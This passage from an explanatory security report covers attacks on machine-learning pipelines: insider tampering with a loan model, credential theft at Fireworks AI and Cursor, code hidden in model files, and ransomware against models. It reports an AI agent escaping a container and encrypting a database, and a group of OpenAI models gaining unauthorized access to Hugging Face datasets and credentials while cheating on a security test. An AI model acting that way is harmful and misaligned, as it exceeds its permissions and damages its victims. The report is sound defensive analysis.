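At this lender, an accomplice wouldn't need the hidden rule. The formula subtracts 0.1 from the log-odds of default for each year at an address, so a form showing 99 years would subtract 9.9 and give the applicant above about a 1 in 100,000 chance of default. The lender could fix that by counting no more than 20 years. An applicant with the same income and debt payments equal to 90% of it would then score about 14% and be turned down, no matter how many years at an address the form showed. To get that person a loan, the insider would need a rule that reads the raw form and overrides the model.

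The lender's normal accuracy test would not detect such a rule. The test uses past loans, none of which has an age of 0, so the rule never applies and the measured accuracy doesn't change. If the test loads the model directly from the registry, it doesn't run the altered scoring code.

Results after release would hardly be more useful. Suppose the lender approves 30,000 of its 50,000 applications a year, and 1,800 of the borrowers (6%) default. The insider gets 50 more loans approved, all of which default, at a cost of $500,000. The default rate rises from 6% to about 6.16%. But the number of defaults would vary by about 40 from year to year through chance alone, and a mild recession would change it far more, so nobody looking at the average would notice the extra 50.

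Comparing individual decisions would easily reveal the fifty hidden approvals. If a second computer scores every application with the approved model from the registry, its decisions should match the live ones exactly, except where staff recorded an override. Each hidden approval would show up as a mismatch, where the lender expects none.

### Controls on changes to a model

The simplest control is to require a second person to approve every change to a live model before it takes effect. The computer has to enforce this rule, because a written policy can't stop people from editing a database that is open to everyone. The lender should also keep every old version of the parameters and record who changed them and when. This log makes a bad change easy to trace and undo, although it doesn't block the change.

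Signing a model guards against changes made after approval. A program computes a short fingerprint of the model file, called a hash, which changes if even one digit of the file is altered. The approver signs the hash with a secret key that the researchers don't have. Before using the model, the live system recomputes the hash and refuses to run if the hashes don't match. The signature protects only what was hashed. At Two Sigma, a signature on the code file alone would have stayed valid throughout the alleged changes, because the parameters were stored elsewhere.

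Two of Hall's controls check results instead. One is to score the company's own staff. The other is to score the same cases with a simple, trusted benchmark model and the main model, so that staff can look into large disagreements. The table gives a judgment of how each control would have worked in Hall's two scenarios and in the two real cases, assuming that the allegations are true.

| Control | Two Sigma | ByteDance | Altered loan labels | Hidden approval rule |
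|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person approves changes | Yes, if the database enforced it | Yes, if it covered code on the training machines | Yes, if it covered edits to old records | Yes |
| Log of every version | Would identify who made the change | Would identify who made the change | Yes, if it covered the labels | Would identify who made the change |
| Signed models and code | Yes, if the signature covered the parameters | Probably | No, since the altered model would get a valid signature | Yes, if the signature covered the scoring code |
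| Approved or benchmark model run alongside | Yes | Partly, by repeating a stretch of training | Only with a benchmark trained on clean labels | Yes |
| Scoring one's own staff | No | No | Perhaps, if staff or people like them benefit | No |

Scoring employees' real details is a poor way to detect the hidden rule because those details don't trigger it. For example, a 41-year-old employee who has lived at the same address for six years gets the same score as before. The check is better suited to detecting altered labels, but it will miss an insider who is paid to help strangers.

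Two Sigma could have set up a very simple benchmark by keeping each approved version of a model and running it every day on the same data as the live version. Any unapproved change that mattered would have made the live forecasts differ from the approved ones. Comparing the live models with each other would also have helped, since two supposedly independent models that suddenly agree on thousands of shares are hard to explain innocently. Hall warns that the benchmark must also be secure, because researchers who can edit both versions can change them together.

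Approval by a second person protects a firm less than it appears to if that person can't tell what a change does. A reviewer who sees only that one parameter among thousands went from 0.31 to 0.27 will probably approve the change. The reviewer needs to see how it affects decisions on test data that the researcher didn't choose. Choosing the data was allegedly part of Wu's scheme, so a firm that let its modelers pick their own tests could have approved a bad model in good faith.

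These controls slow work somewhat. Researchers adjust models constantly, and if a firm makes them wait for approval every time, they may look for ways around it. The firm can avoid most of this by letting them change test copies freely and requiring approval only for the versions that handle clients' money. At the lender, a computer can rescore a year's 50,000 applications with a four-parameter formula in less than a second. Someone would then have to investigate the mismatches, about one a week in the example.

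## Incident reports of stolen datasets and models

Two Sigma and ByteDance accused people who worked for them. An outsider has to gain access first, and many recent thefts began with a stolen credential, a password, key or token that a computer accepts as proof of identity.

### An intruder's route through a pipeline

An intruder might trick a data scientist at the lender into typing a password on a fake login page. The password gives access to the training platform, where staff prepare data, train models and store the results. Data scientists write code there in notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. To save time, people often leave passwords for other systems in their notebooks. The intruder finds the password for the model registry in one of them and downloads the models. Sometimes the intruder doesn't need to steal a password to get in, because someone has left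 a tool open to the internet without one.

Hawkins demonstrated this route on commercial platforms in *Becoming the trainer*. He works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack their systems, and the team has used such methods on its clients. In another demonstration, the attacker used a token that someone had left on a shared drive to get into the store of training code and change a script. The platform automatically fetched and ran the new version, which gave the attacker control of the training machine and access to any passwords in its settings.

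One credential often gives access to both the data and the models because these platforms put the whole pipeline in one place. The lender's data scientists need the 200,000 loan records to train a model and the registry to save and compare models. A second password for the registry adds little protection if it is stored in a notebook that the first password opens. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, used a single key to copy private datasets from one platform and a data scientist's login to copy models from another.

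Hawkins needed only read access to copy a model from Amazon's platform. Read-only access prevents tampering but not copying, although companies tend to consider it safe. With write access to the storage as well, he could replace a model with an altered one, though a signature on the whole model file would have exposed the swap.

The lender could give the monthly training job its own identity, which can only read the loan table and save one new model. The lender's data scientists could then do most of their work on a sample of loans without names, so a thief with one of their passwords would get much less. This is harder for a lender with two data scientists who do everything.

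All of IBM's demonstrations begin with a valid credential. They are good evidence of what an intruder can do with one, but not of how often such attacks happen. Hawkins and Thompson also found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, so some thefts have probably gone unnoticed.

### Code hidden in model files

A company can also let an intruder in by loading a model it has downloaded. Many companies start from a free model that someone else has trained. Some file formats hold only the model's parameters, but others also hold instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the model as it loads the file. In pickle, a common Python format, those instructions can include any command, so loading an untrusted pickle file is as risky as running an untrusted program.

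In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) showed how to hide a well-known ransomware program in the last digits of the parameters of a small, freely available image-recognition model. This might change a parameter from −0.0078125 to −0.0078127, which usually makes almost no difference to the model's answers. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells protection for machine-learning systems.

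To run the hidden program, the attacker also has to add a command to the pickle file that reassembles the program and starts it when somebody loads the model. The model only carries the program in this attack, whereas ransomware such as ENCFORGE targets the models themselves.

The surest defence is a file format that can't run code when loaded. Wickens and colleagues compared 16 formats and found that nine could run code on loading, but SafeTensors, then a new format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, could not. An attacker could still hide a program in the parameters of a SafeTensors file, but loading the file wouldn't start it. In January 2025 PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, began loading only parameters and a short list of safe object types by default.

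Scanning files for dangerous commands seems to have worked less well. Hugging Face already had a scanner in 2022, yet Hawkins and Thompson later described an attack in which more than 100 models on the site carried code that would let an outsider control the user's computer. Scanners also raise false alarms. Wickens and colleagues ran one on an ordinary PyTorch model and got several warnings. Staff who see warnings on every file will soon ignore them.

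The problem also persists out of habit. Hawkins was still using pickle files in his own demonstration more than two years after HiddenLayer's. The lender can avoid the problem by storing its model, which is four numbers, in a text file.

### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. On October 24, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud company that hosted them, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

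Fireworks confirmed that the intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The secrets were keys and passwords, and the incomplete models were presumably checkpoints from unfinished training. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed source as saying that the second breach included tens of thousands of files. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks said it stored no payment card numbers and had found no effect on its main products.

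The breaches also affected people who had probably never heard of Fireworks. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to classify its customers' chats with an AI assistant. Notion confirmed in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that the stolen data included chat transcripts and that the incident affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most of the affected workspaces' transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. The contents of a chat can still identify its writer, however, and Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat.

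Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion learned during the investigation that it had kept the chats, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Fireworks says that its main model-running service keeps no data by default, and that it has no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from that service. Both accounts could be true if Notion's chats went through a different service, such as one that processes large batches of files. Fireworks suspended its batch service after the breaches, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, but the connection is a guess. Customers can't inspect a supplier's disks, so they can only be sure of limiting what it keeps by sending it less data.

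Uber lost more sensitive records in the Fireworks breach, which exposed driver's licence records and personal details of more than 149,000 people, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). The attacker used Fireworks's own valid credentials to open a cloud storage area that Uber had built for Fireworks. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber's alarms never went off, presumably because they were designed to detect unfamiliar users and the attacker appeared to be Fireworks. An alarm based on the number of records read might have worked better, if Fireworks normally read only a few licences at a time.

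Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a proposed class action that a former driver filed against Fireworks on November 17. He alleges that the company's safeguards were too weak for images of driver's licences. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

### From Cursor's training data to its users

The theft from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is the clearest case of an intruder using stolen training data to get further. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that held coding-agent traces, which are records of what an AI assistant read, wrote and ran while helping a programmer. Cursor had permission to train models on the traces. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained the key and copied them.

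Programmers' passwords and keys sometimes appear on screen while an assistant works, so they end up in the traces too. Cursor had removed most of them but missed a few. The attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's online tools, and took old source code, customer support data and more credentials. On October 29 the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor's users get add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

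Cursor said that the traces exposed the credentials of less than 0.01% of its customers, but the intruder needed only a few that worked. The storage area was read-only, which did not prevent the copying.

A program that searches for passwords could have checked the traces before Cursor shared them. It would miss some passwords, as the first cleaning did, so Cursor would also have to keep the traces for a shorter time or share fewer of them. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and Cursor could have deleted any it no longer needed for training.

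In all these cases, the attackers got in through ordinary credential theft. Machine learning was the reason an outside company had access to the data. Notion wanted a model to classify chats, Cursor wanted to train on coding sessions, and Uber probably wanted software to read licences, since the lawsuit mentions information extracted from the images.

The full extent of the damage isn't known. Notion switched off the feature that used the chats, and both Notion and Cursor stopped running models through Fireworks. But investors don't seem to have been deterred. Claims Journal reported in November that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July.

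### Stolen access to AI models

Fireworks blamed a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. Companies usually access a commercial model with a key, and the provider charges the key's owner for every request. A thief can sell access through a stolen key at a discount while the owner pays the full price. Stolen access is easier to sell than a stolen dataset, because far more people want cheap use of a good model than want a particular company's billing records.

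In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz counted at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October, and added three more by November 3. Three of the nine, including Fireworks, blamed stolen credentials. Across the reports, the intruders looked for stored keys, especially those that gave access to AI models.

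Wiz tracked the use of one company's stolen key. Within 30 minutes of the reported break-in at a supplier, someone tested the key with a single request. For the next few days, a program made 14 to 120 requests a day to check that the key still worked. The thieves then made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and about 90% of them succeeded. At 10 cents per successful request, the owner would owe about $72,000.

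Real bills can be much higher. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and a total of $1 million at some organisations.

The owner had about four days to act between the thieves' first test of the key and the flood of requests that followed. The key had previously been used mostly from the supplier's computers, but the thieves' first request came from a home internet address. A rule that accepted the key only from the supplier's network would have blocked that request, and Cursor has since added restrictions of this kind where it can. A daily spending limit would also help, although it might cut off the company's customers on a busy day.

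The damage can put a small company out of business. Zeabur, one of the nine platforms, announced that it would shut down because of its breach.

Two of the platforms blamed attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If they are right, some of the demand for stolen keys comes from people building competing models, who could use the keys to copy a model by querying it while the victim pays for the queries.

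### Other suppliers and Hugging Face

Some cloud customers tell their cloud provider to trust a supplier's account instead of giving the supplier a key, so anyone who controls that account can enter the customer's systems. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an intruder who used credentials from Qubole, a data-processing platform, to enter several customers' cloud systems this way between October 14 and 26, 2026. The intruder read stored data and collected more credentials. The attack did not depend on machine learning. A customer that has stopped using such a supplier should remove the trust, which can otherwise remain in place for years.

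Breaches at suppliers also affect AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, which provided it with data on how people used its website. The breach affected users of OpenAI's developer platform and some people who had submitted help requests.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials at Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

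### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding had access to confidential files as a software engineer at Google. The original indictment, in March 2024, accused him of uploading more than 500 of them to a personal account. The files concerned the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs large models.

In August 2026 a federal judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and ruled that the evidence didn't prove he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

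The two parts of the ruling are consistent. Taking the files was enough for the theft conviction, whatever Ding managed to do with them. The espionage charge also required proof of whom he meant to help, and a clumsy theft is weak evidence of a government plan. The case is therefore strong evidence that an employee could copy valuable AI secrets, but much weaker evidence that a foreign state organised the theft.

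The files were valuable because of machine learning, but copying documents to a personal account is an old method. A competitor with such files might learn to train models more cheaply without getting a finished model. A company that guards only its model parameters would miss this kind of theft. Google's financial loss is hard to measure because it still has its own copies and would lose money only if a competitor used the secrets.

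### Claims by thieves, victims and security companies

Ding's conviction rests on evidence that a jury heard, which is much stronger than a thief's own claim. In June 2026, attackers claimed to have stolen AI models from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Thieves who want a ransom or a buyer have good reason to exaggerate. Even a list of model files would prove little, because a drug company's computers could easily hold dozens of free models that anyone can download.

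If the thieves publish a sample, the company can check a claim like this by comparing the sample's hash, the short fingerprint used in signing, with the hashes of its own models and of public ones. A match with a public model would mean only that the sample was worthless. If the hash matched a private model, that would confirm the theft of that file, but not of the others on the list. Without a sample, outsiders mostly have to decide whether to believe the thief or the victim.

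Victims are usually more reliable, but their first statements often understate the damage. On November 2 Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later it warned that customers' data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final set. Bot Mutiny had found notices covering about 7,870 Uber drivers in three states by November 13, and within days the known total exceeded 149,000. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) was corrected three weeks later to widen its description of who the breach had affected.

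These companies may have had honest reasons for understating the thefts at first. Investigators need time to work out which files an intruder opened, and American states require notices on their own schedules. But an incident database that records only the first announcement will make many thefts look smaller than they were.

Even later reports disagree about which Fireworks breach involved the stolen datasets and incomplete models. Claims Journal links them to the first breach, while KIberblick links them to the second. The difference matters to customers because the first intruder used Fireworks's credentials and the second came through its cloud supplier, so the two breaches need different fixes.

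Security companies often know more than either side because they see many victims at once. Wiz could link the stolen keys to a supplier's breach only because it had records from several organisations. But its customers aren't a random sample, and it has a commercial reason to describe separate break-ins as one wave. Read and McCarthy do, however, admit that no single weakness connects the October attacks. HiddenLayer and IBM also have products to sell, but other researchers can repeat their demonstrations.

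## Forensic reports of ransomware aimed at models and training data

Ransomware locks the owner out of a dataset, while a thief who copies the dataset leaves the original usable. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) compares the ransomware attacker to a burglar who changes the lock on a house and keeps a spare key.

Public evidence of ransomware written to target machine-learning files comes almost entirely from two reports that Sysdig, a cloud security company, published in July 2026. The reports describe an operator that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER and a program called ENCFORGE.

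### How ransomware locks files

ENCFORGE combines two kinds of encryption, as much other ransomware does. It first generates a random 256-bit key and encrypts the victim's files with AES, a fast cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so a machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 10^51 years to find the right one.

The program also encrypts the AES key, because the victim could use an unencrypted copy left on the computer. It does this with RSA, a slower method that uses a public key to encrypt and a separate private key to decrypt. The attacker puts the public key in the program and keeps the private key. Once the program has erased the unencrypted AES key, only someone with the private key can recover it.

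A toy version of RSA shows why the public key doesn't help the victim. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To lock the number 4, the program raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. To unlock 31, the attacker raises it to the power 7 and divides by 33 again, which leaves a remainder of 4. The 7 is the private key. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. ENCFORGE's public key uses a number about 617 digits long instead of 33, and no publicly known method can factor a number that long in a practical amount of time.

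Victims sometimes get their files back without paying. The attacker may mishandle the keys, or a defender may stop the program while the AES key is still in the computer's memory.

ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file to save time, which is usually enough to stop a model from loading. A specialist might recover the untouched parameters, but a model with large gaps would need more training before anyone could rely on it.

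### The attack on a database

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that started on a server running Langflow, a free tool for building applications with language models. Older versions let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw in May 2025 as one that attackers were already using. A fixed version existed, but more than a year after the listing, nobody had updated this server.

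An AI agent, meaning a language model that issues commands and acts on the results, did the technical work. It used the Langflow server to reach another organisation's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. After one failed login, it sent a correct 15-line fix within 31 seconds, too fast for a person. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark later explained that a human still chose the victim and set up the attacking servers, and that someone had obtained the database password separately.

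Paying would not have brought the records back, because the agent generated a random key, displayed it once and never stored it. The Bitcoin address in its ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation but also a working wallet, so Clark could not tell whether the agent had invented the address or the operator had supplied it. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the human behind the attack looked like an amateur. Amateurs may be unable to return the data after a victim pays, even if they want to.

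### ENCFORGE and its list of files

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the same operator returned to the same Langflow server that month with a better tool, ENCFORGE. ENCFORGE stores its AES key encrypted with RSA, so this time a victim who paid could in principle have recovered the files.

Langflow was running in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. But the container had access to the software that creates containers, so the agent could create a new one with full control of the machine. The agent's first attempt to fetch ENCFORGE failed. It then wrote and revised six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds until one worked, did a trial scan of the files and started encrypting them.

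Clark points out that Langflow never needs to create containers. The owner can therefore remove that access without affecting how Langflow works, and an alert for any attempt to create a container should rarely be a false alarm. Updating Langflow would have stopped the attack earlier, but the version that fixed this flaw is no longer enough. CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws, so The Hacker News (2026) recommends a later version.

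ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including model weights, training datasets and vector indexes, which let a program search text or images by similarity of meaning. Clark names 22 types in these categories, about one in eight of the total. Some of them, such as general-purpose data tables, are also common outside machine learning. The rest of the list includes ordinary items such as office documents and stored passwords.

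Clark argues that ENCFORGE targets AI files deliberately. The program's built-in help shows how to add more file types, and both of its examples are model formats. This is good evidence that its author had models in mind, but not that models were the only target. Ransomware that encrypts almost every file would also destroy models, even if its target list left out their formats.

Sysdig found no sign that the attacker copied any data. ENCFORGE has no code for sending files over a network, and the only threat in its ransom note is to delete the key. The operator could still have copied files with another tool, since Sysdig reports that the agent stole passwords in the database attack. But double extortion doesn't seem to have been part of the plan.

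### Signs that the server was a decoy

Security companies often put deliberately weak servers online to watch how attackers behave. Clark doesn't say in either report whether the Langflow server was one of these decoys, but several signs suggest it was.

In August, on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark said that Sysdig had planted hidden text on the system. The text described the location of a file or service in ordinary sentences, sometimes in a rare language, so that only a person or a language model could work out where to go, and the agent went there. Clark also said that the server had no models for ENCFORGE to find. His account of the database attack mentions a stolen file that the agent saved "inside the jail" and that Sysdig logged. The server was still open to the same attack after the agent had used it once, which would be very odd for a company's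 working machine but normal for a decoy.

The server was therefore very probably a decoy. Sekoia, another security company, ran a similar exercise and explicitly called its own attacked AI server a decoy.

Somebody built ENCFORGE, or had an AI build it, and tried to use it against what turned out to be a decoy, but nobody has publicly reported losing a model to it. The Hacker News noted that Sysdig had disclosed a single session, named no organisation and didn't publish how many files the program had encrypted. According to Clark, the database attack had an outside victim, but Sysdig hasn't named it and doesn't describe the loss of any models there. Clark also reads a label in the ENCFORGE session as a sign of a wider campaign. The label suggests that the operator planned to track several targets, but not that there were any others.

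The evidence for all of this comes from Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks. In October, Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) noted that no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the database attack. The same seems to be true of ENCFORGE. Sysdig published enough detail for other security companies to look for the program on their customers' machines, but no second deployment seems to have become public by early December.

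Small slips in Sysdig's account are another reason for some caution. On the podcast, Clark remembered about 130 file types instead of 180. His colleague Crystal Morin said that both ransom notes included the same Bitcoin wallet, but the ENCFORGE note that Clark published has only an email address. That address matches the one from the database attack, so the two attacks are probably linked.

Later accounts made the evidence look stronger than it was. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that ENCFORGE had swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass, when Clark had said only that it could. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes significant financial harm as "realized". A count of articles or database entries would include Sysdig's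 one session several times.

### Rebuilding an encrypted model

Clark claims that encrypted models "cannot be restored" and that rebuilding one costs $75,000 to $500,000. The first claim is not true in general, because a model is a file that its owner can copy. Later in the same report, Clark himself discusses restoring models from backup and recommends keeping copies offline.

Models are also easy to copy. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. An ordinary external disk that writes 100 megabytes a second could store a copy in under three minutes. A company that started from a public base model can download it again, so if it stores the results of its own training in a small separate file, it needs to back up only that file. Simple models like the lender's hardly need a backup if the records survive, and many larger models for tables of data take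 a few hours at most to retrain.

The cost estimate is more reasonable for a company that has lost everything. Clark says it covers renting graphics processors for several training runs, plus the engineers' time, for a typical business's model built on a base model. He doesn't show the calculation, and he uses the top figure inconsistently. At the start of the report he writes that a single model can cost "upwards of $500,000", but later he gives that amount as the upper end of the range. On the podcast it was the cost of a "medium model". The range is best read as a rough guess at what such a project costs from scratch.

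Rebuilding a lost model should usually cost less than developing it did. Clark explains that one training run is fairly cheap and that the money goes on the many experiments needed to find a good one. A team that has kept its code and settings already knows which experiment worked. Suppose it spent $200,000 on a model, with $80,000 going to ten equally priced runs and $120,000 to staff. If it loses the model but keeps the data and settings, it can repeat the best run for $8,000 and spend a few days testing the result. The settings fit in a small text file, so keeping a copy offline is one of the cheapest precautions.

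If the company has a clean copy of the model, it loses only the work done since that copy. Suppose a model takes eight weeks and $200,000 to train, or $25,000 a week, and the team makes an offline copy every week. An attack at a random moment destroys half a week's work on average, which cost $12,500.

| Offline copies | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Every four weeks | $50,000 | $100,000 |
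| Weekly | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Daily | About $1,800 | About $3,600 |

How often a team should copy its work depends on the price of a copy, the chance of an attack and the value of the work. Suppose a copy costs c dollars, the chance of an attack in any week is p, each week's work is worth r dollars and the team copies every T weeks. Copying costs c/T a week, and the expected loss from attacks is p × r × T/2 a week. The total cost is lowest when T = √(2c/(pr)). With copies at $20 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each week, the best interval is about nine days, so weekly copies are close to ideal. If an attack were ten times as likely, the team should copy about every three days.

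These sums hold only if the latest copy is clean. If an intruder got in three weeks before the attack and might have tampered with the model, the team may be able to trust only copies from before the break-in. The average loss then grows to three and a half weeks' work, or $87,500. The team therefore has good reason to keep several old copies instead of overwriting one.

The copies also have to be out of the intruder's reach. In the database attack, the agent logged in to a storage system with the factory-set password and listed areas for backups and machine-learning files. If the server was a decoy, those areas were probably bait, but an intruder could easily do the same at a real company. A disk that someone unplugs after each copy is safe from this. So is storage that blocks all changes for a fixed period, as long as the intruder can't switch off that setting.

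Training data needs a backup even more than the model does. Clark warns that if the data sits on the same machine, the company has to reconstruct it before retraining. The lender could rebuild its labels from the payment ledger, but it may have no other record of what each applicant earned when applying. Vector indexes are less of a worry because software can rebuild them from the documents they cover, if those documents survive.

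### Lending while the system is down

For many companies, the interruption would cost more than the model. The lender receives 50,000 applications a year, or about 137 a day, so a five-day stoppage affects about 685. If it normally approves 60% of them and earns a margin of $400 on each loan, it loses about $164,000. That is 13 times the expected loss in the weekly backup example, even though the lender's model has only four numbers. If half of the applicants came back the next week, the loss would be about $82,000.

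The lender can avoid most of this loss by preparing a fallback. The best one is probably last month's model, since a month rarely changes much. If using it raised the default rate on the 411 loans from those five days by a tenth of a percentage point, the lender would expect less than half an extra default, or a loss of at most about $4,000.

A simple written rule, such as approving anyone whose debt payments are below 30% of income, would do worse. If it approved the same number of people but raised the default rate from 6% to 8%, the lender would have about eight more defaults and could lose up to $82,000, half of what it saved by staying open. The lender would do better to use such a rule only for applicants who are clearly safe and let the others wait. Staff could also review some applications by hand, although 137 a day is a lot for a small team used to a model.

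Either fallback has to work without the main system. An old model on the same server fails when the new one does, and a spare copy is useless if the only credit files are on an encrypted disk. The lender needs a separate machine with its own passwords and its own connection to the credit bureau. It should also limit how much it lends this way each day, because fraudsters may notice that the checks are weaker.

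The agent's speed makes these preparations more important. Morin said on the podcast that the agent took about 30 minutes to attack and destroy the database, and it went from its first escape script to encrypting the decoy's files in less than six minutes. An alarm triggered by sudden mass renaming of model files might save some of them, but only if the response is automatic.

### Checking a restored copy

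After an attack, the owner has to find out whether the intruder changed a model before encrypting it. The simplest check is to compare the restored file's hash with the one staff recorded when they approved the model. This works only if the intruder couldn't replace the recorded hash, so the owner should sign it or keep it on another system.

A matching hash wouldn't reveal poisoning that happened before the approval. The lender could look for that by retraining on an older copy of the data and comparing the two models' decisions.

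Checkpoints from unfinished training are harder to check because nobody approves them. The training program can record a hash each time it saves a checkpoint and immediately send it to a log that the program can add to but not edit. If no hash was recorded, the team could repeat a stretch of training from an older checkpoint, as it would to check for sabotage. It could also run the restored model on a few thousand saved inputs and compare the answers with the old ones, which would reveal general damage but probably not a backdoor.

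The team should restore the model onto a clean machine, and scan the file before loading it if its format can hold hidden code. It also has to fix the weakness that let the intruder in. The Hacker News notes that updating Langflow doesn't cancel passwords and keys an attacker has already stolen, so the owner has to replace those too. Files that a victim has paid to unlock need the same checks as a backup, because the attacker controlled the machine they came from.

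### The RAID-AI self-assessment

*New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) describes RAID-AI, a free checklist that companies can use to assess whether they are ready for a ransomware attack on their AI systems. Behnaz Karimi developed it over two years with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. Both help lead a project on listing the components of AI systems at OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

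A security team uses a website to rate its own company from zero to five on each of a list of controls. Some controls are general, such as recovery, staff training and the protection of sensitive data. Others concern the data, tools and running software of AI systems. The website then shows the weak points, links the controls to two sets of voluntary US government guidelines and produces a report for managers. The assessment covers ransomware aimed at AI systems, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

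The team doesn't have to connect its systems or upload any documents. This makes RAID-AI safe and easy to use, but it also means nobody checks the answers. A company could honestly give itself four out of five for recovery because it makes a backup every night, even if it has never tried to restore one. Two companies with the same score may also mean different things by it, so an insurer or a customer should be wary of comparing them.

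RAID-AI is probably most useful for prompting debate within a company. Karimi recommends filling it in at a workshop with managers, engineers and AI security specialists, who may well disagree about the scores. They can settle the recovery score by giving an engineer an empty machine and last week's backup, and timing how long it takes to get the model making correct decisions again.

### Extortion by threatened poisoning

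An attacker could also demand money without encrypting anything, by threatening to poison a company's training data or claiming to have done so already. Karimi told Poireault that ransomware attacks on AI systems are slowly starting to happen, and gave two examples. One, the Novo Nordisk claim, is about theft. The other is an April 2025 report on ransomware groups using data poisoning. That report is a WordPress blog post by Zoran Mitrovic, head of engineering at Kintra Health, and is very weak evidence of a new kind of crime. Poireault names no company that has received a poisoning demand, and no court record, regulator's finding or forensic report of one seems to be public.

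There are also practical reasons to doubt that the method would pay well. A company with encrypted files can see that the threat is real, and the attacker can prove that the key works by unlocking one of them. A poisoner can't prove a threat as easily, because showing the company a few altered rows helps it find the others, while showing none makes the demand look like a bluff that anyone could email. Even after paying, the company could never be sure that the attacker had listed every change.

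The lender could test such a claim in seconds by using a program to compare the 200,000 rows with last month's offline copy and list every difference, because the outcomes of old loans should almost never change. If someone had switched 500 labels, the lender would restore those rows, retrain the model and ignore the demand.

The threat would be more serious for a company that trains on a constant stream of new data from the public, such as customer reviews or chatbot conversations. The company has no older copy of this data to check it against, and may not know who wrote it. It might pay to avoid months of doubt about its model, so criminals may yet try this.

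## Experiments on altering a loan application

A loan applicant who can't encrypt the lender's files or edit its database can still attempt an evasion attack by changing what she writes on the form. Researchers have tried such attacks on many credit and fraud models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how they set up the test, especially what they let the attacker change.

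### The cheapest change that works

Suppose x is the true application, x′ is an altered one and f is the model. The attacker wants to

minimise cost(x, x′) such that f(x′) = "approve", x′ matches x in every field the attacker can't change, and x′ breaks none of the rules that connect the fields.

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack in nearly this way and treats a larger distance between the two applications as worse for the attacker.

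The applicant the lender refused earns $40,000, pays $18,000 a year on her debts and has lived at her address for two years. Her score misses the cutoff by 0.4. Suppose the lender gets the debt figure from a credit bureau, so she can change only her income and her years at the address on the application.

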